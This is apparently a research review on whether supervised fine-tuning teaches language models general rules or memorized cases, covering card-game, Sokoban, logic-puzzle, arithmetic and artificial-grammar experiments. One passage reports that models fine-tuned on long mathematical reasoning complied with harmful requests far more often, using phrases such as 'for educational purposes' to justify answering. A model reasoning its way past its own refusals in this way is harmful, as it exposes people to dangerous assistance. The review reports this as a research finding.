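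An invalid response doesn't show what the model is doing instead. To find out, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", in which the prompt gives the new rule but the scoring follows the old one. If the prompt says J is worth 5, a correct answer to the hand J, 4, 2, 8 is (5 − 4 + 2) × 8. The fake environment rejects that answer and accepts 10 + 4 + 2 + 8, which counts J as 10.

Llama, fine-tuned on answers without written reasoning, solved 0.71 of the hands under the training rule and 0.00 with face cards worth 5. It scored 0.68 in the fake environment, so it could still play almost as well as before, but only with J, Q and K at their old values. Both models showed a similar pattern in Sokoban. Llama scored 0.92 under the training rule, zero under all three renamings and 0.90 in the fake environment. Qwen scored 0.98, zero and 0.93 in the same conditions.

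A specific wrong answer can reveal which rule the model used. The triangle example checks this on a single problem, and the fake environment checks it across a whole test set. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives an example from tool use. A fine-tuned model has to work out a ticket's original price from a tool that returns the discounted price. The discounted price was 0.2 of the original in training and 0.1 in the test. The tool returned 18.8, so the right answer was 188. The model correctly stated that the discount was 0.1, but then wrote 18.8 / 0.1 = 94, which is the result of dividing by the old value, 0.2. This is a single case, but it shows that asking a model to repeat a rule is a poor test of whether the model uses it.

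A high score in the fake environment can't show whether the model learned a rule without its condition or recalled training examples. A deck gives only 1,820 different four-card hands if suits and order are ignored, and some of those have no solution. With 10,000 training examples, a randomly dealt test hand has probably appeared in training, perhaps in a different order. Llama could have learned that J is worth 10 and then worked out a formula, or it could have stored 10 + 4 + 2 + 8 as the answer to J, 4, 2, 8. Either way, it would score well under the old rule and in the fake environment, but fail when J is worth 5.

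### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If a constant prompt causes the problem, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues trained new models on prompts that changed the card values from example to example. Some prompts gave J, Q and K the same value, such as 8 or 9, and others gave them the values 7, 8 and 9. For Sokoban, the researchers replaced the names of the moves in each example with four random words and explained what the words meant.

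They also added a chain of thought to the training answers and compared the results with those from reinforcement learning after a short SFT warm-up. The table gives Llama's success rates on the card game.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 12 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
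| Answers, varied prompts | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0 |

With varied prompts, success on face cards worth 5 rose from 0.00 to 0.64, and success in the fake environment fell from 0.68 to zero. The model had started to use the values in the prompt. This is strong evidence for the frozen-prompt hypothesis and against Chu and colleagues' conclusion that SFT inherently fails. The leftover line in Chu and colleagues' printed prompts is also a less likely cause, because Lin and colleagues' prompts give the new values in both places and Llama trained on answers alone still scored 0.00.

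Yet varied prompts barely improved performance on Chu and colleagues' original test, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. The success rate was 0.06 on that test, 0.04 when the hand included a number from 14 to 19, and zero with five cards instead of four. The model had learned to read the rule but not to solve hands with unfamiliar numbers.

Stored answers could explain this pattern. With J worth 5, the hand J, 4, 2, 8 becomes 5, 4, 2, 8, an ordinary hand that has probably appeared in training. A model could replace J with 5 and then recall a formula for those four numbers. With J worth 12, it has no such formula to recall. The model may instead calculate its answers, but without written steps it can only handle numbers it has practised on. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

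The chain of thought made the larger difference. Llama solved 0.80 of the hands that included a number from 14 to 19, although its fine-tuning examples never contained those numbers, so memorized solutions can't explain the result. Xie and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that written reasoning helps models with harder logic puzzles. Llama still solved only 0.18 of the five-card hands, or 0.23 when the prompts were also varied.

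Training on written reasoning also produced much of the improvement that Lin and colleagues attribute to varied prompts. Even with a frozen prompt, Llama trained on chains of thought scored 0.91 when face cards were worth 5. The same kind of training helped much less in Sokoban, where success on the renamed moves was only 0.21 to 0.43 without varied prompts and 0.95 or above with them. Perhaps a written solution to a card hand starts by listing the card values, which makes the model refer back to the prompt, while reasoning about Sokoban can keep using "up" and "down" until the final answer.

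Qwen's card results fit the hypothesis less well. After training on answers with a frozen prompt, it scored 0.61 under the training rule and 0.23 with face cards worth 5. It scored only 0.01 in the fake environment, so going back to the old values explains almost none of the drop. Varied prompts still raised the score to 0.71. In Sokoban the same model behaved as the hypothesis predicts, so the model alone doesn't explain the exception.

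A frozen sentence about face cards also can't explain all of Chu and colleagues' results. When they kept the rule fixed and changed the cards in the images from black suits to red, SFT lowered the score from 23.6% to 13.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2%. SFT had made the model worse at recognizing the cards, which is a different problem from ignoring the rule. Reinforcement learning also did well on frozen prompts in both studies, so a frozen prompt is harmful only in combination with something else about the training.

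Models may fail when the rule changes because training moves them too far from where they started. Lin and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the weights. The strongest penalty raised Llama's success on the renamed Sokoban moves from zero to between 0.48 and 0.67, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.77 under the training rule. Peng and colleagues consider another possible cause, that models memorize instances instead of theorems.

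Two choices by Lin and colleagues make SFT look better than it should in the comparison with reinforcement learning. First, they chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its average score on the tests themselves, which inflates the results. This can't explain a gap as wide as 0.00 against 0.64, but the differences between the last three rows of the table are much smaller. Second, the chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B, which they had already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from it and kept the correct ones. Llama was therefore imitating a model that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, while the Llama in the bottom row had to improve mostly through its own attempts. The results show that SFT can pass on a flexible way of solving the problem, but not that SFT could have produced it in the first place.

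### Does training on mathematics help with other subjects?

The later dispute is mostly about whether what a model learns in one subject helps it in others. Researchers fine-tune a model on mathematics and test it on programming, science or general knowledge. These tests don't replace a rule from training with a conflicting one, so a model's score doesn't show whether it would follow an instruction that changes a card's value.

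In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little in some other subjects and was worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had stopped around this point. When Ren and colleagues continued to eight passes, scores on programming, science and instruction following fell at first but ended above the pretrained model's. They conclude that some reports of poor generalization came from stopping too soon.

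That advice doesn't carry over to the changed-instruction test, where Lin and colleagues saw accuracy under new rules rise early and then collapse as training continued. Yu and colleagues note a similar conflict between their results and a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues, in which out-of-distribution performance first improved and then declined, and suggest that the choice of tasks may explain it. Longer training can teach a model to reason better and, if the prompt never changes, to ignore the prompt.

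Repetition also helped. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave better results than one pass over the full set. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 59.9% with eight passes and 46.8% with one.

The most surprising result came from a toy game. In Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. Ren and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 Countdown problems with long chains of thought, which try a combination, check it, and go back when it fails. They compared this with training on the mathematics problems, either with the long reasoning or with only the final step-by-step solution. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B:

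| Training data | AIME24 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final solution only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

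Countdown teaches no geometry, biology or programming, so the gains can't come from new facts about those subjects. Ren and colleagues attribute them to procedures such as checking a result and backtracking. By contrast, Chu and colleagues' SFT on a very similar game, without long reasoning, made the model worse at the game itself once the card values changed.

It is less certain that the model learned these procedures from the game. A strong pretrained model may already know how to check and backtrack, and Countdown may only have made it do so more often. Results for other models suggest this. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at reasoning, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on 500 mathematics problems after the same Countdown training. When Ren and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, on the mathematics data, it wrote long answers but gained little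 or got worse.

The procedure can also carry over to situations where it does harm. After training on mathematics with long reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. Ren and colleagues searched the responses for phrases used to justify answering, such as "for educational purposes". These phrases appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the model has learned to persist through obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, it has retained a procedure without the conditions for using it. The phrase counts are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

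### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object to the earlier comparisons for a different reason: reinforcement learning and SFT don't train on the same amount of data. Their reinforcement learning run samples eight solutions to each problem, while a typical SFT dataset contains one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores over twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. The pretrained model averaged 33.8, and the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem reached 34.9 when the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the solutions, and 38.7 when the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote them.

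Hou and colleagues then ran SFT on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, 138,264 in total, of which 98,641 had wrong final answers. SFT now averaged 43.7 with solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning, and 44.4 when a tenth of them were replaced with solutions from Qwen3-14B. They describe the higher score as better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence supports a tie, because the lead of 0.6 points is only about one standard error and they didn't repeat the training with other random seeds.

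The source of the solutions mattered as much as the number. When all 138,264 solutions came from Qwen3-14B, SFT averaged only 36.7. As in Lin and colleagues' study, SFT worked best when the examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The two studies make it hard to argue that SFT can only memorize, but reinforcement learning was still important for producing the examples.

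Some of what looks like generalization in the averages may also come from giving answers in the expected form. Four of the twelve tests account for almost nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning. One of them is MMLU-Pro, whose questions offer up to ten options, so guessing should give a score of around 10. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1, probably because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of its responses.

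Hou and colleagues' results on repetition seem to contradict those of Ren and colleagues. Hou and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, using fewer distinct solutions and repeating them lowered the average. The scale of the experiments may explain the difference, since one pass over Hou and colleagues' data covers almost seven times as many solutions as one pass over Ren and colleagues'. Ren and colleagues also found that, at eight passes each, the larger dataset was better than the smaller one.

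To find out what the additional solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-32B, to label the methods in each one. Merging similar labels left 138 methods, including modular arithmetic, proof by induction and the Pythagorean theorem. A few methods were very common and most were rare. A dataset with one solution per problem covered 101 of the 138, and one with eight solutions per problem covered 132.

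They then removed the solutions that used rare methods and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, compared with 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers, for the model trained on the ordinary data. Practice with a method in mathematics thus made the model more likely to use it elsewhere and to succeed with it. These counts don't measure how much the rare methods contributed to overall accuracy.

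Hou and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a one-layer transformer after a single training step. Suppose each training question can be solved by $K$ methods, but a new question can be solved by only one of them. If that method's share of the training solutions is at least $1/\log K$, SFT almost always succeeds. If its share is $1/K$ or less, the probability of a correct answer is at most one half. Reinforcement learning succeeds in both cases, because every correct method earns the same reward and the model learns them all about equally. The proof is about whether a model has learned a method well enough to use it on a question that requires it.

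It doesn't cover a model that uses a method the question doesn't call for, and neither do the experiments. The label "Pythagorean theorem" means only that a solution used the theorem, whether or not the triangle had a right angle or the model checked for one. The training data could even include solutions that misapply a theorem. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of the solutions with wrong answers, and a solution that applies the theorem to a 60-degree triangle but calculates correctly might well have passed.

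## Altered problems, withheld cases and learning curves

In Chu and colleagues' card game, the rule changed between training and testing. Other researchers keep the rule fixed and vary the cases. They alter a training problem slightly, withhold a whole region of problems from training, or follow individual problems through training to see when the model begins to solve them. These designs work well for detecting whether a model has stored its training examples, but less well for distinguishing a surface shortcut from a rule, because a cue that predicts the answers throughout the training data usually predicts them in the new cases too.

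### Altered logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each character in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out which characters are knights and which are knaves from their statements.

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a different group, gives a short example. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knave, his statement is false. Its first half is also false, so its second half must be true, and Zoey is a knave. Zoey is a knave in both cases, so her claim is false and Oliver is a knight.

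Now suppose that Zoey says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight." Oliver's statement still makes Zoey a knave, so Zoey's new claim is also a lie, and Oliver must be a knave too. A model that recites the old answer gets Oliver wrong. The rule is the same for both versions and for any number of people. If $B_i$ means that person $i$ is a knight and $S_i$ is that person's statement, a solution has to make this formula true:

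$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \wedge (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N)$$

Xie, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles, replaces a statement or part of one, and makes sure that the answer changes. It can also leave the logic alone and change the names, the order of the statements or the words for the two roles. Their memorization score combines a model's accuracy with its consistency ratio (CR), the share of solved puzzles that it still solves after an alteration:

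$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved before and after alteration}}{\text{total}}$$

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 45 of them after the alteration. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.5, and its score is 0.45. A model that solves only 10 puzzles, and still solves 5 of them after the alteration, scores 0.05. This score is low because the model fails most of the puzzles, so it isn't evidence of good reasoning.

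For each puzzle size from three to eight people, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 puzzles, either with answers only or with written reasoning. The memorization score reached about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. The score was higher when a puzzle's logic changed than when only its wording did, with one exception discussed below. Accuracy on new puzzles rose along with the memorization score.

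The score can rise just because the model solves more training puzzles. Suppose that early in training the model above solved 20 puzzles, 4 of them consistently. Its score was then 0.16, although 80% of its solutions failed after an alteration. By the end of training its score was 0.45, although only 50% failed. Xie and colleagues found that the number of Llama's solutions that failed after an alteration also grew during training, while their share of all solutions shrank.

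Other results show that the models learned more than a list of answers. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256 on average. There are about $10^{24}$ puzzles of that size, so very few of the test puzzles could have closely matched one in the training set.

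Another experiment trained Llama only on wrong answers. The researchers switched the role of at least one randomly chosen person in every training answer, and Llama still improved. They suggest that it learned from the roles they had left correct. But if every possible number of switches was equally likely, an average of three of the five roles were wrong in answers to five-person puzzles, so it is unclear how Llama improved. GPT-4o mini did not improve on five-person puzzles when all the training answers were wrong, but could when no more than half were.

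The exception among the changes of wording was a prompt that swapped the definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, and Llama's memorization score rose to about 80%. The swap changes the instructions, not just their wording. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. Lin and colleagues' frozen-prompt hypothesis would also explain these results, since a model can fit the training puzzles without using the definitions.

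A model that reasons unreliably can also fail on an altered puzzle. Comparing training puzzles with new ones helps separate unreliable reasoning from memorization, because a model can't have memorized a puzzle it never saw. Xie and colleagues found that solutions to training puzzles were generally more fragile than solutions to new ones, which is better evidence of instance recall than the score alone. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used another control, although it tested released models without fine-tuning them. It altered famous puzzles, then moved the altered puzzles into unfamiliar settings. Every model did better in the unfamiliar settings, so resemblance to the famous versions caused some of the errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles, where models confidently repeated solutions that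 no longer worked.

*Logic-RL* used the memorization score to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. The starting model, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, solved 19% of puzzles with two to eight people. After reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, it solved 89% overall and 67% of those with eight people, a size missing from the training data. SFT on the starting model's own correct solutions raised test accuracy only slightly, while the memorization score rose quickly.

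This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to. Xie, Huang and colleagues took their training answers from a program that solves every puzzle. *Logic-RL* took its answers from a model that solved only 2% of seven-person puzzles, and kept the shortest correct solution, so its SFT data probably contained mostly easy puzzles and brief reasoning. The puzzles are also no longer a hard test for the best models. In 2024 the best ordinary models solved 11% of eight-person puzzles, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini solved 83%.

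Altering puzzles can separate instance recall from something more general, but it can't show that the more general thing is the logical rule. The same program writes the original, altered and new puzzles, so all three share any regularity in how it builds statements. Simple text features such as word counts partly predicted which puzzles a model would still solve after an alteration, with a score of 0.63 for GPT-4o mini trained on answers and 0.79 with written reasoning, where 0.5 is guessing. That could mean the models used surface cues, or just that wordier puzzles are harder.

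### Sums with a hole in the middle

A slightly altered puzzle may still closely resemble examples in the training data. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed those similar examples. They arranged all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in a grid and cut out a square around 50 + 50, containing the 441 sums in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, inclusive. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the sums outside the square and tested it on those inside.

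A model that has learned to add should do as well on problems in the withheld square as on any others. Every number in the square occurs elsewhere in the training data, and so does every total. For example, 50 + 50 is missing, but 50 + 20 and 30 + 70 are included. A model that works from similar examples should fail where the training data has none nearby. Hu and colleagues call these two ways of solving a problem rule-based and case-based reasoning. They use "case-based" to describe a pattern of behaviour, and don't claim that the model literally looks up old cases.

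When the researchers withheld 30% of the sums at random, GPT-2 answered all the withheld sums correctly. When they withheld the square, less than 5% of the data, GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges but left a hole of wrong answers in the middle. The same kind of hole appeared for addition in base 9, addition modulo 113, the formula $a + 2b + 3$, and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. It appeared wherever the researchers placed the square. A smaller square of 121 sums left no hole, and larger squares lowered accuracy further. Larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, also had holes.

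The random split shows why an ordinary held-out test can be misleading. A perfect score on 3,000 unseen sums is weaker evidence that a model can add than it seems, because each of those sums had neighbours in the training data, and a model can get from 49 + 50 to 50 + 50 without knowing how to add in general.

The holes are also inconsistent with pure instance recall, because a lookup table would have failed on every sum in the square, including those at the edge. GPT-2 had learned something that extended slightly beyond its examples, perhaps a way of interpolating between known sums. One advantage of withholding a region over altering single problems is that the pattern of errors shows how far the learning extends.

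In another version, the model added digit by digit in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer, and it failed on only part of the withheld square. It could solve 42 + 43, for example, but not 47 + 48. The tens column of 47 + 48 needs the step 4 + 4 + 1, which no training example contained, while 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4, which occurs in many. The errors formed triangles bounded by the lines where a carry begins. The model recalled steps instead of whole sums, so it could combine familiar steps into new sums, but it had not learned how to add a carry to digits it hadn't seen with one.

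Hu and colleagues then tried to teach the procedure itself. In rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short program for column addition, and the training response quotes each line, applies it and updates the variables. They trained the models on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% with a scratchpad. GPT-3.5 got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right after only 100 training examples.

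The remaining errors came mostly from carrying out steps, not from choosing them. For example, when a model had to remove the last digit from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, it sometimes removed the last two. The model still followed the right rule, so it would be unfair to count this mistake as a failure to generalize.

It is a large improvement, but it doesn't quite show that the same model moved from cases to rules. The main test used longer numbers, which are a different challenge from the missing neighbours in a withheld square. The program was also in the prompt during the test, so the model had to retain a way of executing written instructions more than the rule for addition. GPT-3.5's success with 100 examples suggests that it could mostly follow such instructions already.

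Withholding cases is also different from withholding a rule. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) trained models (not fine-tuned language models) on visual pattern puzzles and left out one of the rules that generate them. A sequence model scored 92.62% on puzzles with the rules from training and 47.00% on puzzles with the missing rule. The paper interprets the drop as a sign of pattern memorization, but a model could learn every rule in its training data perfectly and still have no way to work out the missing one. Hu and colleagues' square is a fairer test because the sums outside it contain everything needed to work out the sums inside.

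### Learning an artificial grammar

It is hard to know how much arithmetic a model had already learned in pretraining. An invented language avoids this problem. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars to compare fine-tuning with in-context learning, which puts the example strings in the prompt and doesn't change the weights.

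The main grammar builds its strings from three kinds of block, each with two versions: 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 87 or 987. Rules one level up join three blocks into a larger unit, for example 65 31 87 or 31 65 87, and further rules arrange those units. Where the rules allow alternatives, each is equally likely. Unlike natural language, the grammar defines exactly which strings are correct, and a program can check any given string.

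As the models trained, their loss fell even on strings with small mistakes, so a low loss on new strings is not enough to show that a model has learned the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues therefore introduced a discriminative test, which compares the loss on valid strings with the loss on invalid ones. They made the invalid strings by adding, deleting or replacing symbols in valid ones, and used the checking program to confirm that the results were outside the language. The hardest version of the test changes a single symbol.

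The test result is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose two valid strings have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and two invalid strings have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. The valid string has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The test compares losses only within each model, so it can fairly compare models whose losses differ for unrelated reasons.

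The researchers tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings (512, for example), every model scored above 0.99 on the single-edit test. Scores for in-context learning varied much more, and with up to 32 examples in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral models averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models 0.59. Replacing the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data made in-context learning much worse but had little effect on fine-tuning.

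None of the test strings appeared in training, so a fine-tuned model could not pass by recalling whole strings. The single-edit test is less able to show whether a model learned the grammar or a shortcut. One edit can turn a block into its other version, as when 645 becomes 65, and the string stays valid. Any other single edit breaks a block. For example, changing 65 to 69 produces a sequence that never occurs in a valid string. A model that had learned only the six blocks, and not how the grammar orders them, could in principle detect every invalid string in the test. An AUC of 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the models learned the blocks, but not that they learned the upper levels of the grammar. A stricter test would use intact blocks in a forbidden order.

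Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on languages made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. Fine-tuning lost its advantage on these languages, with both methods performing about equally. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule, which the researchers describe as limited out-of-distribution generalization.

It is debatable whether the models should have done better, since they had no indication that the rules had changed. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should assign low probability to strings from a different grammar, just as it does to strings with mistakes. Good performance on the nearest language may only mean that the two languages share most of their patterns. The result shows how specific the learned knowledge is, but a low score isn't evidence against rule learning in the way that failure on withheld addition problems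 is.

### Accuracy before memorization

The tests so far examine models after fine-tuning, but *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) studies them while they are being fine-tuned. By the end of fine-tuning, many models can reproduce nearly all of their training solutions, yet some solve new problems much better than others. Kang and colleagues suspected that this difference was visible earlier, before a model began to copy its training solutions.

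In one of their training problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The training solution halves 48 to get 24 and adds the two numbers to get 72. During training, a model might reach 72 with different wording, write out the training solution exactly, or double 48 instead of halving it and answer 144. The first case is the interesting one, because the model has apparently solved the problem without copying the solution.

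Kang and colleagues measure copying by the perplexity of the training solution. They count an example as memorized when its perplexity falls to a cutoff $p$ or below. For each example, they take the highest accuracy the model reached at any epoch before that point. If $A_m$ is the accuracy at epoch $m$ and $P_m$ is the perplexity, the pre-memorization accuracy is

$$\min\left\{\max_{m' \le m} A_{m'} \cdot \mathbf{1}[P_{m'} > p],\; A_m\right\}$$

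The term $\mathbf{1}[P_{m'} > p]$ is 1 when the model has not yet memorized the example and 0 when it has. The outer minimum lowers the result if the model later gets worse at the problem.

Suppose the perplexity cutoff is an illustrative 1.5. On one problem, a model's accuracy over three epochs is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, while its perplexity falls from 3 to 2 to 1.1. The third epoch doesn't count because its perplexity is below the cutoff, so the pre-memorization accuracy is 0.6. On another problem with the same perplexities, the accuracy is 0, 0 and 1.0, so the pre-memorization accuracy is 0. The model reaches perfect training accuracy on both problems, but it shows signs of being able to find a solution for itself only on the first.

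Averaged over the training set, this number closely matched accuracy on new problems. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data. This average explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy, since it approached 100% both in models that generalized well and in models that didn't.

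The close match is not very surprising. A training problem that the model has not yet memorized is much like a new problem, so accuracy on such problems should be similar to accuracy on a test set from the same source. The measure still requires a test set, because the researchers chose the cutoff that best predicted test accuracy. One to three training runs were enough to find a cutoff that worked for other runs with the same model and data.

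The measure is most useful for individual examples. Kang and colleagues took training problems that a model answered almost perfectly and made its response start with a phrase such as "First" or "We know that", which the training solution did not contain. Accuracy fell much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy than on the others. On those problems, the model seems to have relied on reciting the solution from its first word. When they generated more training problems similar to these, the model needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy on GSM8K as when they added problems at random.

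*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when training continues after that, by comparing the same Llama 3.1 8B run after three and ten epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.4%, but the perplexity of the correct test solutions was 4.5 times higher after ten epochs. The model still found right answers but assigned much lower probability to other ways of writing them. With an added opening phrase, it averaged 74.1% after three epochs and 72.4% after ten.

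Heavy memorization did a little damage in this study. On six other sets of problems, the average score fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Almost half of that drop comes from MMLU-STEM, where the score fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Its questions have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests trouble with the answer format more than with mathematics.

Pre-memorization accuracy separates examples that a model can solve only by recall from those it can solve some other way, but it doesn't show whether that other way is a rule or a shortcut. On a training set of right-triangle problems, a model that squares and adds whenever "right angle" appears would have high pre-memorization accuracy, and only a near-miss test would reveal the shortcut.

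### Curves that a memorizer can imitate

*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows that when general behaviour appears before item-specific behaviour on a learning curve, the model need not have learned the general rule first. The paper challenges the claim that GPT-2, during pretraining, learns what a class of verbs has in common before it learns the peculiarities of each verb.

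The evidence for that claim came from the words GPT-2 predicted after each verb. The verbs fell into two classes, one including "give" and "sell" and the other "go" and "walk". Class knowledge counted as present once at least 10% of the verbs were reliably closer to verbs of their own class than to those of the other. Item knowledge counted as present once the average difference between verbs of the same class passed a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, class knowledge appeared about 50 training steps before item knowledge. The order was reversed in a simple word-counting model, which seemed to confirm that GPT-2 was doing something more abstract.

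Houghton and Kapatsinski built learners that can't form abstractions. Each learner keeps a separate tally for every verb, shares nothing between verbs and has no representation of classes. After $n$ observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a following word $t$ as

$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000, and $k$ sets how cautious the learner is. With $k = 0.001$, a single sighting of a word raises its estimated probability from 0.1% to about 50%. With $k = 1$, the same sighting raises it only to about 0.2%.

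Changing $k$ alone reversed the usual order. With $k$ at 0.1 or below, item knowledge appeared first in at least 98% of the simulations. With $k$ at 0.5, the two orders were about equally common. With $k$ at 1, class knowledge appeared first in 70% and item knowledge in 17%. In a version without random noise, class knowledge appeared first in 85%.

The reversal happens because the class criterion only compares distances, while the item criterion requires a difference of a certain size. The class criterion can therefore be met while all the verbs still look nearly identical, as long as verbs in the same class are slightly closer together. A cautious learner's estimates move slowly, so it meets the class criterion long before the item criterion. An incautious learner meets the item criterion after seeing a few words.

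The simulations show that the order of these two events doesn't prove abstraction, but not that GPT-2 is a memorizer. Houghton and Kapatsinski leave open whether GPT-2 learns abstractions first. They also question whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a neural network, since learning about "give" partly means learning what it has in common with "sell".

Their critique doesn't directly address Kang and colleagues' measure, but a similar problem could affect it. An answer such as 72 is much shorter than the solution leading to it, so a model that is slowly memorizing both might produce the right answer while the full solution still has a high perplexity. The measure would count this as success before memorization. For a whole dataset, the comparison with test accuracy guards against this mistake, because a model that had only memorized would fail on new problems. For a single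 training example, the only safeguard is the check with a different opening phrase.

Pure memorization cannot produce some learning curves. Du and colleagues' addition models gave the correct totals for the corrupted items before they learned the wrong ones, which would have been impossible if the models had only stored each addition separately.

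## Testing whether a model checks a rule's premises

In nearly all of the tests with altered puzzles, withheld sums and learning curves, the rule holds for every case, so a model's failure to check whether the rule applies does not lower its score. Peng and colleagues' central argument is that ordinary SFT, on problems paired with solutions, teaches a model to associate keywords with theorems and to apply a theorem wherever its keywords appear, without checking its conditions. They propose fine-tuning on text that states each theorem together with its conditions. They report large gains in accuracy, but it is much less clear that the models became better at checking conditions.

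### Two errors and a probe for each

The paper describes two recurring errors. Premise oversight means applying a theorem without checking that its preconditions hold, as when a model answers 5 for the third side of the triangle with sides 3 and 4 and a 60-degree angle. Entity misassignment means choosing a suitable theorem but applying its conclusion to the wrong objects, which is a failure of role binding.

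To measure premise oversight, Peng and colleagues asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle and varied the angle B. Their score is the difference between two probabilities:

$$s = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$$

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.2 scores 0.5. The score should be positive when angle B is 90 degrees and negative otherwise. Each question also had a misleading version, which contained the words "right angle" even when B was not 90 degrees.

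Varying the angle shows more than a single question would. A model that lacks the condition should score high at every angle, and one that relies on the phrase should score high whenever the phrase appears. A model that has learned the condition only roughly might score high at 85 degrees and low at 30. Peng and colleagues found that models often favoured the theorem at angles where it doesn't hold, and that the misleading words had a strong effect. The models seem to combine a surface shortcut with a rule that lacks its condition.

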